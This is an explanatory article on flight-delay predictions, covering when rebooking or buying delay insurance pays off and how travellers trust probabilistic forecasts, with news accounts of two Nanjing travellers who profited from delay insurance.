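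Realtid's *Du är på flygplatsen men missar planet* (2026) points out that the app does not measure security queues live. The Swedish news site adds that a traveller who misses a flight because of a queue normally gets nothing from the airline or from the travel cover in Swedish home insurance. When about a hundred SAS passengers missed flights at Stockholm's Arlanda airport in December 2021, the airline rebooked them free of charge, although it was not obliged to.

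### Whether to rebook

An early warning is most useful to a traveller who can still change flights. Suppose moving to an earlier flight costs $100, and a long delay would make the traveller miss an event worth $400. If the earlier flight is sure to arrive in time, changing is worthwhile when the chance of a long delay is above 25%.

A traveller may prefer to wait for more certainty before switching flights, but other passengers may take the remaining seats. Suppose switching costs $100, a long delay would cost the traveller $400, and the chance of a long delay is 40%. The airline will know for certain in two hours. If a seat is sure to remain, waiting costs an average of $40, because the traveller pays the $100 only if the delay is real. If there is only a 30% chance that a seat will remain, waiting costs an average of $124, so it is better to switch now. Waiting is cheaper only if the chance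 of finding a seat later is above 50%.

An early alert helps passengers partly by letting them take seats that others would have had. If a hundred people want the last ten seats, app users may get them first, but the number of seats stays the same. The advantage shrinks as more people subscribe. Time Out (2026) reports Flighty's claim that two out of three US flights carry at least one of its users. Early rebooking helps passengers as a group only if it fills seats that would otherwise have flown empty, or gives them to people who need them more.

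Travellers who rebook on their own may have to pay for the new flight themselves. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Consumer buys a new flight to avoid a 12-hour delay* describes a British traveller who bought a different flight home and claimed the cost from a travel insurer. The ombudsman agreed that the policy did not cover the new flight, but thought the insurer should pay the £50 benefit for a 12-hour delay. A traveller acting on an app's prediction could have a weaker case, because the airline may not have announced a delay.

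Waiting for a delayed flight also has risks, because it may be cancelled. In another case, *DRN-4540769*, an airline sent a message at 8:51 saying that an 11:50 flight was delayed, and later cancelled it because of bad weather. The couple who complained had already checked in and were due to spend two nights in a European city before joining a cruise. The chance of cancellation can therefore matter more to travellers than the predicted length of the delay.

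### Whether to buy insurance

Delay insurance pays a fixed sum when a flight is late enough. Shine's *Flight delay insurance* describes a policy from the Chinese budget carrier Spring Airlines that cost 20 yuan and paid 200 yuan for a delay of three hours or 400 for six. If few delays last six hours, the policy pays out more on average than it costs when the chance of a delay of at least three hours is above 10%.

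The insurer can make money if most customers buy without checking the forecast. Suppose 5% of these customers' flights are at least three hours late, so the average payout on a 20-yuan policy is 10 yuan. A traveller who buys only when the risk is 30% receives an average of 60 yuan per policy. If such travellers buy one policy in five, the average payout across all policies rises to 20 yuan, which leaves the insurer nothing to cover its other costs.

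The South China Morning Post's *Flight delay insurance in China* quotes a frequent traveller, Philip Yu, who would buy the insurance when the route or weather makes a delay likely. Other policies it describes cost 20 to 30 yuan and pay 200 to 300 yuan after a two-hour delay, so buyers would again break even if the chance of such a delay were about 10%.

### One threshold for four decisions

The next table compares the break-even probabilities in these examples with Google's original threshold of 80%.

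| Decision | Event that matters | Break-even probability | Effect of waiting for 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Book a longer connection | Missing the shorter one, with a four-hour wait | 26% | Almost never books it |
| Leave home an hour later | The flight leaves at least an hour late | 90% to 95% | Leaves later too readily |
| Change to an earlier flight | A delay long enough to miss the event | 25% | Changes too seldom |
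| Buy delay insurance | A delay of at least three hours | 10% | Buys too seldom |

An 80% threshold is too high for three of the four decisions and too low for the fourth. A single "delayed" label also does not show what length of delay the probability refers to. A flight with an 80% chance of leaving 15 minutes late might have only a 5% chance of leaving three hours late.

Google hoped its predictions would "manage expectations and prevent surprises", and did not offer them for making these decisions. A high threshold is sensible for Google's purpose because it avoids worrying people unnecessarily. But the same service could help with decisions if it showed a few quantiles of the predicted departure time. For example, "Very unlikely to leave before 18:30, and might leave as late as 21:00" would help both a traveller deciding when to set out and one worried about a connection.

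### How people use and trust probabilities

An experiment with bus arrival times suggests that travellers can use information about a forecast's uncertainty. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) re-examines the experiment, in which participants made 40 decisions about when to go to a bus stop, with rewards that depended on the result. Some saw only a single predicted arrival time, while others saw the uncertainty as text or a chart. Those who saw the uncertainty achieved about 97% of the best possible expected reward, about five percentage points more than those who did not.

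According to the re-analysis, every distribution in the experiment had a different average, so a perfectly rational participant who knew the set of distributions could have worked out the uncertainty from the single time. The displays helped because they made the information easier to use. They might help flight passengers more, because a predicted 60-minute delay can be nearly certain on one day and very uncertain on another, and passengers cannot tell which from the number alone.

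A service can show uncertainty without losing much trust. In five experiments with 5,780 participants, on subjects such as global warming and immigration, showing uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed it in words instead of numbers. The effect may differ for flight delays, because passengers soon learn whether a forecast was right.

A traveller's own experience is a poor test of a forecasting service because warnings are rare. If an app flags 5% of flights, someone who takes 20 flights a year receives about one warning a year. Even if 80% of the app's warnings are correct, the first has a one-in-five chance of being a false alarm, and the traveller may stop trusting a well-calibrated service. Another traveller could trust a poor service for years because its first few warnings happened to be right.

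Repeated changes to a forecast could also affect trust. In a dissertation on snow forecasts and school closures, Burgeno notes that keeping a series of forecasts consistent can make them less accurate. The same trade-off arises when new data cut a predicted flight delay from 60 minutes to 20. If an app withholds the update for consistency, travellers who have not yet left home may miss their flights.

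How much travellers would pay for reliability is harder to measure. *Chasing Tails* (2026) notes that experiments usually ask drivers to choose between imaginary routes, so participants do not experience the consequences of their choices. The paper instead studies waiting with real consequences. Flighty's paid version costs $59.99 a year, which is worth paying at the FAA's value of time if it saves 77 minutes. But subscribers also get gate predictions, maps and a record of their travels, so the price does not isolate what they pay for delay forecasts.

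### The Nanjing insurance case

In 2020, police in Nanjing arrested a traveller surnamed Li who had collected almost 3 million yuan (about $420,000) from delay insurance. Li had worked in the airline industry and had claimed for nearly 900 delays since 2015. According to the Chinese news site Kankanews, Li picked flights that were often delayed, checked the weather and bought up to 40 policies using the details of friends and relatives. Chen (2020) reported in *Controversy as Woman Claims 3m Yuan Insurance for Flight Delays* that Li then kept or cancelled the reservations depending on the weather.

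Buying several policies per ticket made the scheme far more profitable. Suppose each unused ticket costs 100 yuan in cancellation fees, and each policy costs 20 yuan and pays 200 if the flight is delayed. With one policy per ticket, the buyer spends 120 yuan and needs a 60% chance of delay to break even. With eight, the buyer spends 260 yuan and receives 1,600 if the flight is delayed, so the break-even probability falls to about 16%. The buyer could identify many flights above that level from historical delay rates and a public weather forecast.

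Many people online at first admired Li for outwitting the insurers. Lawyers disagreed about whether it was a crime to insure flights that the buyer never meant to take, since Li had paid the premiums and could not cause the delays. Police later stated in a notice that Li had also fabricated proof of delays and lied about flight information. We therefore cannot tell how much of the money came from forecasting and how much from fraud.

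Kankanews reports that in a second Nanjing case, an executive surnamed Tang used simple forecasts of rain, snow and fog to book flights likely to be late or cancelled, and received 707 insurance payouts in half a year. They totalled 141,400 yuan, or 200 yuan each, before the cost of premiums and tickets. Tang had bought other people's personal details to make the bookings, and police suspected insurance fraud.

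In both schemes, the forecasts only moved money from insurers to Li and Tang, and other customers may eventually have paid through higher premiums. Neither scheme made flights more punctual or helped passengers avoid delays. Insurers with better forecasts than their customers could charge more for flights likely to be delayed, leaving travellers with little to gain from checking the weather.

Insurers could also limit the number of policies per flight, but Kankanews notes that they had no shared database for checking what a customer had bought elsewhere. They could stop selling policies several days before departure, when weather forecasts are still unreliable. That would remove much of the advantage of buyers like Tang, but it would also prevent last-minute travellers from buying cover. It would do little about flights that are late all year round, which insurers would have to price separately.
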